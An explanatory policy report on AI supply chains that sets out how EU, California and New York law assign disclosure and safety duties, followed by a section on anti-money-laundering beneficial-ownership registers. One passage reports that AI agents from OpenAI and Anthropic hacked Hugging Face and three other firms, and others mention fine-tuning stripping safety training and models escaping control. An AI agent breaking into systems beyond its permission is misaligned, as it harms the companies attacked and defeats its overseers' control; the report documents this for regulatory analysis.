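# Who carries disclosure and safety duties when AI models pass through layered supply chains

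## What is an AI supply chain, and where can responsibility get lost in it?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that train an AI model, adapt it, sell access to it and build it into products. Most of these models are general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and suit many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that sells software for sorting job applications seldom trains such a model itself. It rents or downloads one from a supplier, which may have got the model from somebody else. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace this arrangement to a change in how firms make software. One company used to finish a program and ship it, but a product now often combines services that several companies run, and keep changing, on their own computers.

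Laws on general-purpose models place duties mainly on the company that first trained the model, while other AI laws give the builders and users of finished systems their own duties. Some are disclosure duties, such as telling a regulator about a serious incident, a customer about a model's limits, or the public about the tests a company runs. Others are safety duties, which include testing a model, building safeguards against misuse, and responding when something goes wrong. Companies need information to meet disclosure duties and control over the model to meet safety duties, but the company with the information is often not the one with control. For example, a reseller can disclose whose model it sells but cannot repair it, and the developer who can repair it can hardly report an accident at a customer's customer if nobody tells the developer about it.

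### How a model passes from hand to hand

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and change the model. A developer can keep the weights private and offer an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's computers. The developer can then monitor those requests and update or withdraw the model when it likes. It gives up most of that control if it makes the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

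Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the upstream developer (the organisation that first trained the model) supplies the model and the computing, and the customer supplies data and knowledge of its trade. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite work that put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, deliberately or by accident. In an experiment they cite, fine-tuning on common and harmless datasets was enough to weaken a model's safety training.

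Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The distiller needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so an API account is enough. The student is a separate model with its own weights.

### Who can see and change what

Williams and colleagues list the actors in the supply chain, from computing suppliers to the user. The table follows their order but leaves out data suppliers and app stores, and adds the distiller, the reseller and the application company.

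| Actor | What it does | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing provider | Supplies chips and data centres | Its customers and how much computing they use | Who gets computing |
| Upstream developer | Trains the model | Training data, test results, known faults, its direct customers | The model, its safeguards, the terms of access |
| Model hub or cloud host | Offers models for download or through its own API | Who has an account, and which models they take | Which models it offers, and on what terms |
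| Downstream modifier | Fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model | Its own data and purpose, seldom the original training | Its own version: deeply if it holds the weights, less through an API |
| Distiller | Trains a student on a teacher's answers | The answers, not how the teacher came to give them | Everything in the student, nothing in the teacher |
| Reseller | Sells access to a model that someone else runs | Its buyers and their requests | Price, added instructions, which model answers |
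| Application company | Builds a model into a product | The product, its customers, whatever documents its supplier hands over | The product and the choice of supplier |
| User | Puts the product to work | The output and the brand name | How far to rely on it |

One company can appear in several rows. Microsoft, for example, trains models, hosts other firms' models and sells finished products. Modifiers are the hardest to count. The model hub Hugging Face alone held over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many were apparently altered versions of earlier ones.

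A company can change what a model does without altering its weights by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add such instructions but can see only its own. The result may also affect someone other than the user. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call this person the recipient in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. For example, a job applicant whom the software rejects had no part in producing the result and no contract with anyone who did.

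### An invented chain

This section uses six imaginary companies to make the handovers easier to follow. It gives amounts of computing in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) because several laws use the size of a training run to decide who has which duties.

- Developer D, in California, trains a model, M, with 3×10^26 FLOP.
- Firm F fine-tunes M with 3×10^24 FLOP, 1% of what D used.
- Firm S trains a student on M's outputs with 6×10^24 FLOP, or 2%.
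- Reseller R sells access to M, with or without D's permission.
- Company A is D's affiliate: the same owners control both. A operates abroad.
- Company P, in Germany, sells the final product.

P's product might run on M, supplied directly by D or through A. It might instead run on F's version, S's student model, or whatever R chooses to pass along. P's customers would have trouble telling which, and P might too.

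### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about the companies beyond them. If R buys from D and sells to P, then P sees R, and D sees at most an account in R's name. The chain may also change too quickly for anyone to map, since a service can use different suppliers depending on the data it receives.

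To judge a risk, someone has to know how the model was developed and what people are using it for, as well as who is in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains nobody knows enough about both the model's development and its use. Reed and colleagues give reasons why users may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the information as a trade secret, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination, as when F's changes and P's instructions are harmless separately but not together.

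The paper bases the concept of the horizon on how cloud services work, and did not measure how far any company can see. Companies could see further than they do. In 2023 the paper found few if any checks on who the customers of AI services were or what they intended. It suggests know-your-customer checks, like those that require a bank to establish who a client is before serving them, and says these would let companies see one or two steps further. Some of the limited visibility suits suppliers. The paper describes some whose standard contracts keep the right to change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through its use.

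Public disclosure does little to make up for the information lost along the chain. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. The companies involved had reported only 33 of the incidents. Their earlier filings had mentioned the type of risk in 58% of cases where they supplied the AI system, but in 24% where they only used someone else's. The filings are meant for investors, and the sample excludes private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can learn little from these figures about what companies tell regulators in confidence. In the EU, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities and not to the public. Still, the lower rate among users is what we would expect if knowledge is lost along the chain, though the study suggests instead that companies that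 only use AI may include its risks in general warnings about product defects. Such warnings can miss risks specific to AI systems, such as a supplier changing a system without telling the companies that use it.

### What a map of the chain shows

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the network from public documents. They began with 36 large model providers and searched Google for each one's partnerships and deals, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They found more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They used a language model to process each document twice and extract every relationship between two organisations, such as who supplied, funded, owned or sued whom. They then checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. Four had sources they could not check, and one was a settled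 deal listed as a proposal.

The search turned up about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering left 4,520, with 37,472 links between them. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the links between companies, and about 85% of those that concern models. These shares count links rather than money, and the authors expect that revenue would look even more concentrated.

The map also gives some idea of how many organisations a developer may know little about. Counting only supply relationships, OpenAI has 311 direct ties, upstream and downstream combined, but 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of it. At least 541 of those are therefore customers of its customers.

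That count needs care because it follows companies rather than models. One branch runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to Baseten, a hosting firm, but Microsoft offers its own family of models through Baseten. The map can also leave out an intermediary. It lists ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, as a direct customer of OpenAI, but ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, according to the same entry. The map can therefore show a regulator which companies deal with each other, but it cannot reliably show which model a product runs on or which companies that model passed through.

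About 80% of its links rest on a single document, private deals are missing, the sources are mostly in English, and coverage is densest around the large developers. I expect the small and secretive end of the chain, which includes R, to be the worst covered, because a reseller that hides where it gets its access is unlikely to announce it publicly.

### Four ways a duty can lapse

When an AI model passes from one company to another, a duty can go unmet because the law assigns it to nobody, the responsible company lacks the means to perform it, nobody can identify that company, or nobody can enforce the duty against it. These problems have different fixes, and more than one can occur in the same handover.

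The first case is a law that covers only whoever carries out a very large training run. It covers D but may give F and S no duties, even if F has removed M's safeguards and nobody has tested S's student, because F used only a hundredth of D's computing and S a fiftieth. D can say that it made neither F's model nor S's, and no one has broken a rule.

P may be in the opposite position, with a clear duty and no way to carry it out. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical system that reads CVs and scores applicants using another company's model. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm that builds the system is responsible for its risk management, documentation and accuracy, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence the firm would need. Cobbe and colleagues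 warned of this while the Act was still a draft, and added that companies which can never assure compliance may pretend that they can. The Act has since put duties on model developers too, including a duty to pass information down the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) still finds significant asymmetries between the parties, and notes that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a finished system should not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. That would be fair to P, but it would protect P's customers only if someone else were responsible for those layers.

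The trouble with R may be that nobody knows who R is. Some resellers run what researchers call shadow APIs, which do not document where their access comes from and which get around a developer's regional limits. The website may belong to a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, and the company's beneficial owner, the person who actually controls it, may not be named anywhere. A regulator can then write a sound duty for resellers but not know whom to enforce it against.

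A poses a different problem because it is abroad, even though everyone may know its name and address. Cobbe and colleagues describe companies placing parts of their work in countries whose laws suit them, and add that enforcement remains difficult even when a law claims to apply beyond its borders, as the AI Act does. If P buys its access from A, a German authority that wants M's test results can compel P, but P does not have them, and A, which may well have them, may decline to answer.

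## Which disclosure and safety duties fall on the first developer?

The first developer's main duties come from the EU's AI Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. D, the hypothetical developer, trained model M with 3×10^26 FLOP. That is above every computing threshold in these laws, so D has nearly all the duties a first developer can have.

### Whom the EU treats as the developer

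Under the AI Act, disclosure and safety duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets this definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

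The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, covers who counts as the provider in harder cases. A company that orders a model from another firm and puts it on the market is the provider, even though it did not train the model. Hosting someone's model does not make a model hub the provider. A developer outside the EU is the provider even if somebody else brings its model into the EU inside a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded use there. If it has, the duties pass to the company that built the product. For example, if D's terms ruled out Europe and P, the German application company, used M anyway, P would have to document M's training despite having had no part in it.

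The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission says this is about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Training M took 3,000 times as much compute. The threshold is only a guide. The rules don't cover a model that only forecasts the weather, however large it is, but they may cover a model below the threshold if it can do many different tasks.

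### The four duties of Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
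- give information to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their rights;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider outside the EU, such as D, must also appoint a representative there. These duties mostly concern disclosure, and Article 53 sets no safety standard for models to meet.

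### What the developer must hand down

The second duty matters most to a company like P. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information P should receive, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider has to offer this information without waiting for a request and keep it up to date.

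Test results and known faults are not on that list. Article 53 also requires the information to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. That requirement should cover at least the serious faults, but the same provision protects trade secrets, so D can argue for withholding the results that P most needs. The duty is also owed only to companies that build AI systems, and the Article does not mention resellers or the people who use the finished product.

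P would have a stronger claim if its product scored job applicants, because the Act classes that as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. It also made breaches punishable by fines, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The two companies decide the terms of the agreement, although the AI Office may publish voluntary templates. D has many customers, so it will probably offer P a standard contract.

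A more specific duty in Article 25 applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The first provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, though the written agreement has no such exception. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk itself unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. By excluding them, D could avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

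### What open-source developers need not disclose

A developer that releases a general-purpose model as open source does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, so D could not use it for M.

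To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists licence terms that disqualify a model, including a ban on commercial use and a cap on the number of users. A developer also loses the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for hosted access or selling commercial licences alongside free academic ones.

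The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already transparent. That is partly right, since P can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as it likes. But P cannot tell from the weights what data the developer trained on or which faults it found, and would have to pay for tests that the developer may already have run. Article 25 is stricter, because it excuses suppliers of open-source components from the written agreement but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Once that rule applies, an open-source developer will apparently need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on its model, including companies that downloaded it without contacting the developer. The Article does not specify how the developer and these companies should find each other.

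### Safety duties for the largest models

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale along the supply chain. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in estimates of training compute. That margin could decide a borderline case but not M's, where training compute was thirty times the threshold.

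The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. The risks it must assess include those from the model's use, and so from products that other companies build with it.

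A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, developers who sign it must examine at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must test the model both on its own and inside larger systems, give independent evaluators a role, and hold the model back if they find the risk unacceptable. The paper says that following the code creates a legal presumption of compliance. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus say it does not, but that providers may use the code as evidence.

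### What applies in the EU at the end of 2026

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked the model hub Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation but could do so that month, and fines could reach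 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. A developer's duties before release are therefore uncertain even when everyone knows who the developer is.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, including employment and education (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Omnibus also postponed Article 25, so at the end of 2026 P can expect the information in Annex XII but cannot insist on a written agreement. The delay may last longer for some products,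 because a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems that public authorities use, which must comply by August 2030.

The Commission alone supervises M, while a German authority will normally supervise P's product. If P and D belong to the same group of companies, the AI Office generally supervises it instead.

### California and New York

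California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover fewer companies than EU law does. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the two laws now share their thresholds and much of their wording.

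Both apply to frontier developers, companies that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a developer that used 5×10^25 FLOP would have all the EU's safety duties but none of these. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes many of a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the basic report covers only matters such as contact details, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Only they must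 publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they test for catastrophic risk, decide whether to release a model, and secure its weights. They must justify any important change to the framework within thirty days. Both states also require large developers to send the authorities a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. New York also requires a statement of who owns the developer.

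All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The definition of these incidents is narrow. In New York, catastrophic risk means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, through a weapon, a crime or attack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. Theft of M's weights would be reportable if it led to death or injury, but not on its own. A model that rejects qualified job applicants falls outside the definition.

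Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the penalty section names only large frontier developers. The act has no exemption for open-source models.

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that companies which only use, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. The RAISE Act also has no equivalent of Article 53's duty to inform such companies. P would learn from D only what D makes public, and D may redact trade secrets from that material.

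The table sets the duties side by side. "Provider" has the EU's meaning, and the open-source exemption applies only to the first two rows.

| Duty | Trigger | Who bears it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation | General-purpose model, roughly above 10^23 FLOP | Provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU: information for builders | Same | Provider | Companies building AI systems on the model |
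| EU: copyright policy | Same | Provider | No named recipient |
| EU: training-data summary | Same | Provider | The public |
| EU: notification | Reaching 10^25 FLOP, or knowing that training will | Provider | Commission, within two weeks |
| EU: evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Provider | No named recipient |
| EU: serious-incident reports | Same | Provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
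| EU: written agreement, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Use of a model in a high-risk system | System provider and its supplier | Each other |
| California and New York: frontier AI framework | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Large frontier developer | The public |
| California and New York: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer; more content if large | The public |
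| California and New York: critical-incident reports | Incident involving such a model | Frontier developer | State authorities, within 15 days or 72 hours |
| California and New York: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's financial regulator, in confidence |

### The bills before Congress

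Federal law could replace the state duties. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to publish information, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

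The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, is aimed at very few companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the firms that would face audits twice a year. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, presumably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal system of oversight for frontier AI. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thinks it could become the first comprehensive system of this kind.

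A Senate draft might bind more companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on "AI firms", let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws. How far down the chain that duty would reach depends on how the final text defines an AI firm. The House proposals, like the state laws, regulate developers, so if a House proposal replaced the state laws, companies like P and R would probably still have no duties under it.

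### Should the first developer carry most of the load?

The practical argument for concentrating duties on D is that a regulator can closely supervise a few large developers, but not the makers of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that large developers also have more expertise and money than their customers. Some safeguards work better in the model itself. If M can reproduce private data from its training, D can reduce the problem once. Otherwise, each customer would have to build its own filter, and some would do it badly. Lighter duties downstream also spare small firms. The Commission gives this as its reason for treating a company that fine-tunes a model as its provider only when the changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

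The case against is that D cannot see what its customers do. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. D can test whether M would help someone make a weapon, but not whether P's instructions and data will lead M to rate older applicants lower.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks. D should test for dangers that come from the model's abilities, so concentrating duties on D makes sense for those. Dangers that depend on how the model is used need to be handled by someone closer to the user. The AI Act roughly follows this division, with Article 55 for D and the high-risk rules for P. Article 55 is already in force, but the high-risk rules don't take effect until December 2027. The two state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, where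 the case for relying on D is strongest.

Incident reporting fits this division badly. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when D concludes that an incident has happened, or learns enough to have good reason to believe so. If P notices the accident and tells nobody, the period never begins. P could report directly to New York's regulator, which must accept reports from the public, but the RAISE Act does not require P to tell either the regulator or D.

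## How does anti-money-laundering law find the people behind shell companies, and how well does it work?

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to state who owns them. R, the hypothetical reseller, has no such duty, and its owner could hide behind a shell company. Police, banks and tax offices have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the remedies governments have tried come from anti-money-laundering law.

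### How companies hide a person

A shell company does little or no business, but it can own property, sign contracts and hold a bank account like any other company. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes how people could set one up online in dozens of countries, within days or even hours, for as little as a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. A firm may use one to hold its shares in another firm, for example. Businesses called corporate service providers sell shell companies, file the papers and pay the government's fee. Many also supply a nominee, a person who lends their name as director or shareholder and follows someone else's instructions. The official record then names the nominee instead of the person giving the instructions.

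Owners can also chain companies together across several countries, so that each country's register shows only the next link. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, gives an example in which Company 1 belongs to Company 2, which belongs to Company 3 and John. A trustee holds Company 3 on behalf of a trust, and Mary has influence but no recorded stake. An investigator who checks every country's commercial register will at best find John and the trustee, but not Mary or the people who set up the trust and benefit from it.

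Sometimes there is no record of who controls a shell company. In December 2009, a search in Bangkok turned up North Korean arms, bound for Iran, on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. According to Findley and colleagues, there was no information on who controlled the company. One provider had told them in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

### Who counts as an owner

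Anti-money-laundering law focuses on a company's beneficial owner, who ultimately owns or controls it, rather than its legal owner, whose name is on the shares. Under the usual rule, as the Tax Justice Network describes it, a person counts as a beneficial owner if they hold more than 25% of the company. If nobody does, the company must name whoever has "control via other means", such as through a right to appoint most of the board, a veto over important decisions, or a private agreement with a nominee.

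If a company applies the control test only when the ownership test finds nobody, a front man with 30% of the shares can end the search before it reaches the person giving the orders. British law and the EU's new regulation avoid this by applying both tests to every company.

The law also needs a rule for counting shares that someone holds indirectly, through other companies. Suppose a woman owns 60% of company X, and X owns 40% of company Y. Multiplying the two gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24% of Y, which is below the threshold, so she declares nothing. But her majority in X lets her decide how X votes all its shares in Y. A control test therefore counts the full 40% as hers, so she must declare.

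Both figures are correct. She would receive 24% of Y's profits if both companies paid out everything they earned, and she controls 40% of Y's votes. The votes matter more to an investigator who wants to know who directs Y. Multiplying the stakes also makes it easier for an owner to hide by adding layers. If she owns 60% of the top company and each company owns 60% of the next, her share falls to 36% at the second company and 21.6% at the third, although she controls all of them.

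The control test can also miss an owner. Someone with 40% of X may not have a majority there, so the test would attribute none of X's stake in Y to that person, even if X owned most of Y. The table applies both methods to four arrangements, assuming in each that the woman has no other source of control over X.

| Arrangement | Her share of Y by multiplying | Her share of Y by looking through companies she controls |
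|---|---|---|
| She owns 60% of X, and X owns 40% of Y | 24% | 40% |
| She owns 60% of W, W owns 60% of X, and X owns 60% of Y | 21.6% | 60% |
| She owns 40% of X, and X owns 70% of Y | 28% | 0% |
| Five nominees each own 20% of Y and vote as she tells them | 0% on paper | 0% on paper |

A law that uses only one method will miss some people. British law treats a company's holdings as belonging to anyone with a majority stake in that company. The EU's new regulation normally multiplies the stakes along the chain, but it also counts anyone who controls a company that holds 25% or more of the next one, so the woman in the first row would have to declare. The regulation also covers the third row.

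Neither calculation helps with the five nominees. The woman is a beneficial owner because she has control by other means, but the authorities will learn of it only if somebody tells them or they find the agreement. If a company reports that it can find no beneficial owner, EU law requires it to name its senior managers, but a hidden owner can hire those managers too.

### The international standard and the European registers

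The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standard. It cannot pass laws, but it evaluates countries and publishes the results, and more than 200 jurisdictions follow its recommendations. Recommendation 24 covers companies, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements.

For a long time Recommendation 24 required countries to make sure that the authorities could find out who owned a company, but let each country decide how. In 2012 Findley and colleagues identified three ways to do this. Police could investigate, but their powers stop at the border. Registers could record owners, but the researchers knew of only one that did, in Jersey. The law could also require corporate service providers to identify their customers, which the researchers argued was the only realistic option.

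Governments have since put much more emphasis on registers. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains that Recommendation 24, as revised in March 2022, requires countries to give authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on owners. Countries must combine several sources of this information, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023) calls a "multi-pronged approach". A review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists the sources: a register or similar mechanism, the companies' own records, and the records of banks and other businesses that must check their customers. A register of companies is of limited use if the top of the ownership chain is a trust that nobody records, so FATF also revised Recommendation 25, which covers trusts and similar arrangements, in February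 2023 and then published its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024).

Britain opened a public register of "people with significant control" in 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or controls it in another way. For years Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, accepted what companies filed without asking for proof. A 2023 law let the agency question and reject filings, and since November 2025 new directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity. The timetable gave existing ones a one-year transition period. The check confirms who a person is but not whether they control the company, so a nominee with a valid passport can pass.

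The EU required central registers in a 2015 directive and opened them to the public in 2018. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in *Sovim*, a case from Luxembourg. The court held that letting anybody look up an owner seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went further than was strictly necessary. It left the registers and authorities' access to them in place. It also accepted, as U4 points out, that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information.

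The EU wrote that compromise into a new directive in 2024, which gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest. At the same time it passed Regulation 2024/1624, which contains the combined ownership and control test and applies from July 2027. The regulation sets the threshold at 25% or more and lets the Commission choose a lower figure for riskier kinds of company.

### The American register

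Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to give the authorities a central record of who owns companies in the United States. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, implemented it through *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022). Companies had to name anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control, and newer companies also had to name whoever filed the papers to create them. The public could not see this information. The rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

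Most of those companies had until January 2025 to file. Before the deadline, a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and a second order followed in January. The government got both orders lifted by 18 February, but two weeks later the new administration stopped enforcing the law against American companies. An interim rule of 26 March exempted all American companies, so the law still covered only about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States.

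The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so a Delaware company with a foreign owner reports nothing. Foreign companies must still name their foreign owners but not their American ones, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans names nobody.

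In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The court rejected a small-business association's claims that Congress had exceeded its power to regulate commerce and that the required reports amounted to unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court declined to hear two other challenges in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

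Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to challenge the exemption on 27 October 2026, arguing that FinCEN had rewritten the law to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the exempted share at 99.9% of businesses, which fits the figures of 32 million and 20,000. The states want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun.

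GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the final rule took effect immediately, although the law requires a 60-day delay for major rules. It also found that the exception FinCEN relied on to skip the delay did not apply.

States could fill the gap, but only New York has its own reporting law. It took effect in January 2026, but its scope depends on the federal rules, so the state requires reports only from limited liability companies formed abroad, as Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) explains.

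### An attempt to buy anonymous companies

Findley and colleagues tested how hard it is in practice to hide behind a shell company. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the provider needed. They counted a reply as compliant if the provider wanted a certified copy of a government photo document, partly compliant if it wanted weaker proof, and non-compliant if it wanted none.

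Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Many never replied, so the researchers also calculated the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an untraceable company. It was about 12 internationally and 11 in the United States.

Despite that small difference, American providers were much less likely to reply. In the American sample 77% of emails got no answer, against 49% in the international sample. Among the providers who answered, 41.5% of the Americans asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 of the 1,722 American providers asked for certified documents. The silence was seldom a deliberate refusal, because most of the silent firms also ignored a harmless follow-up question about whether they were still in business.

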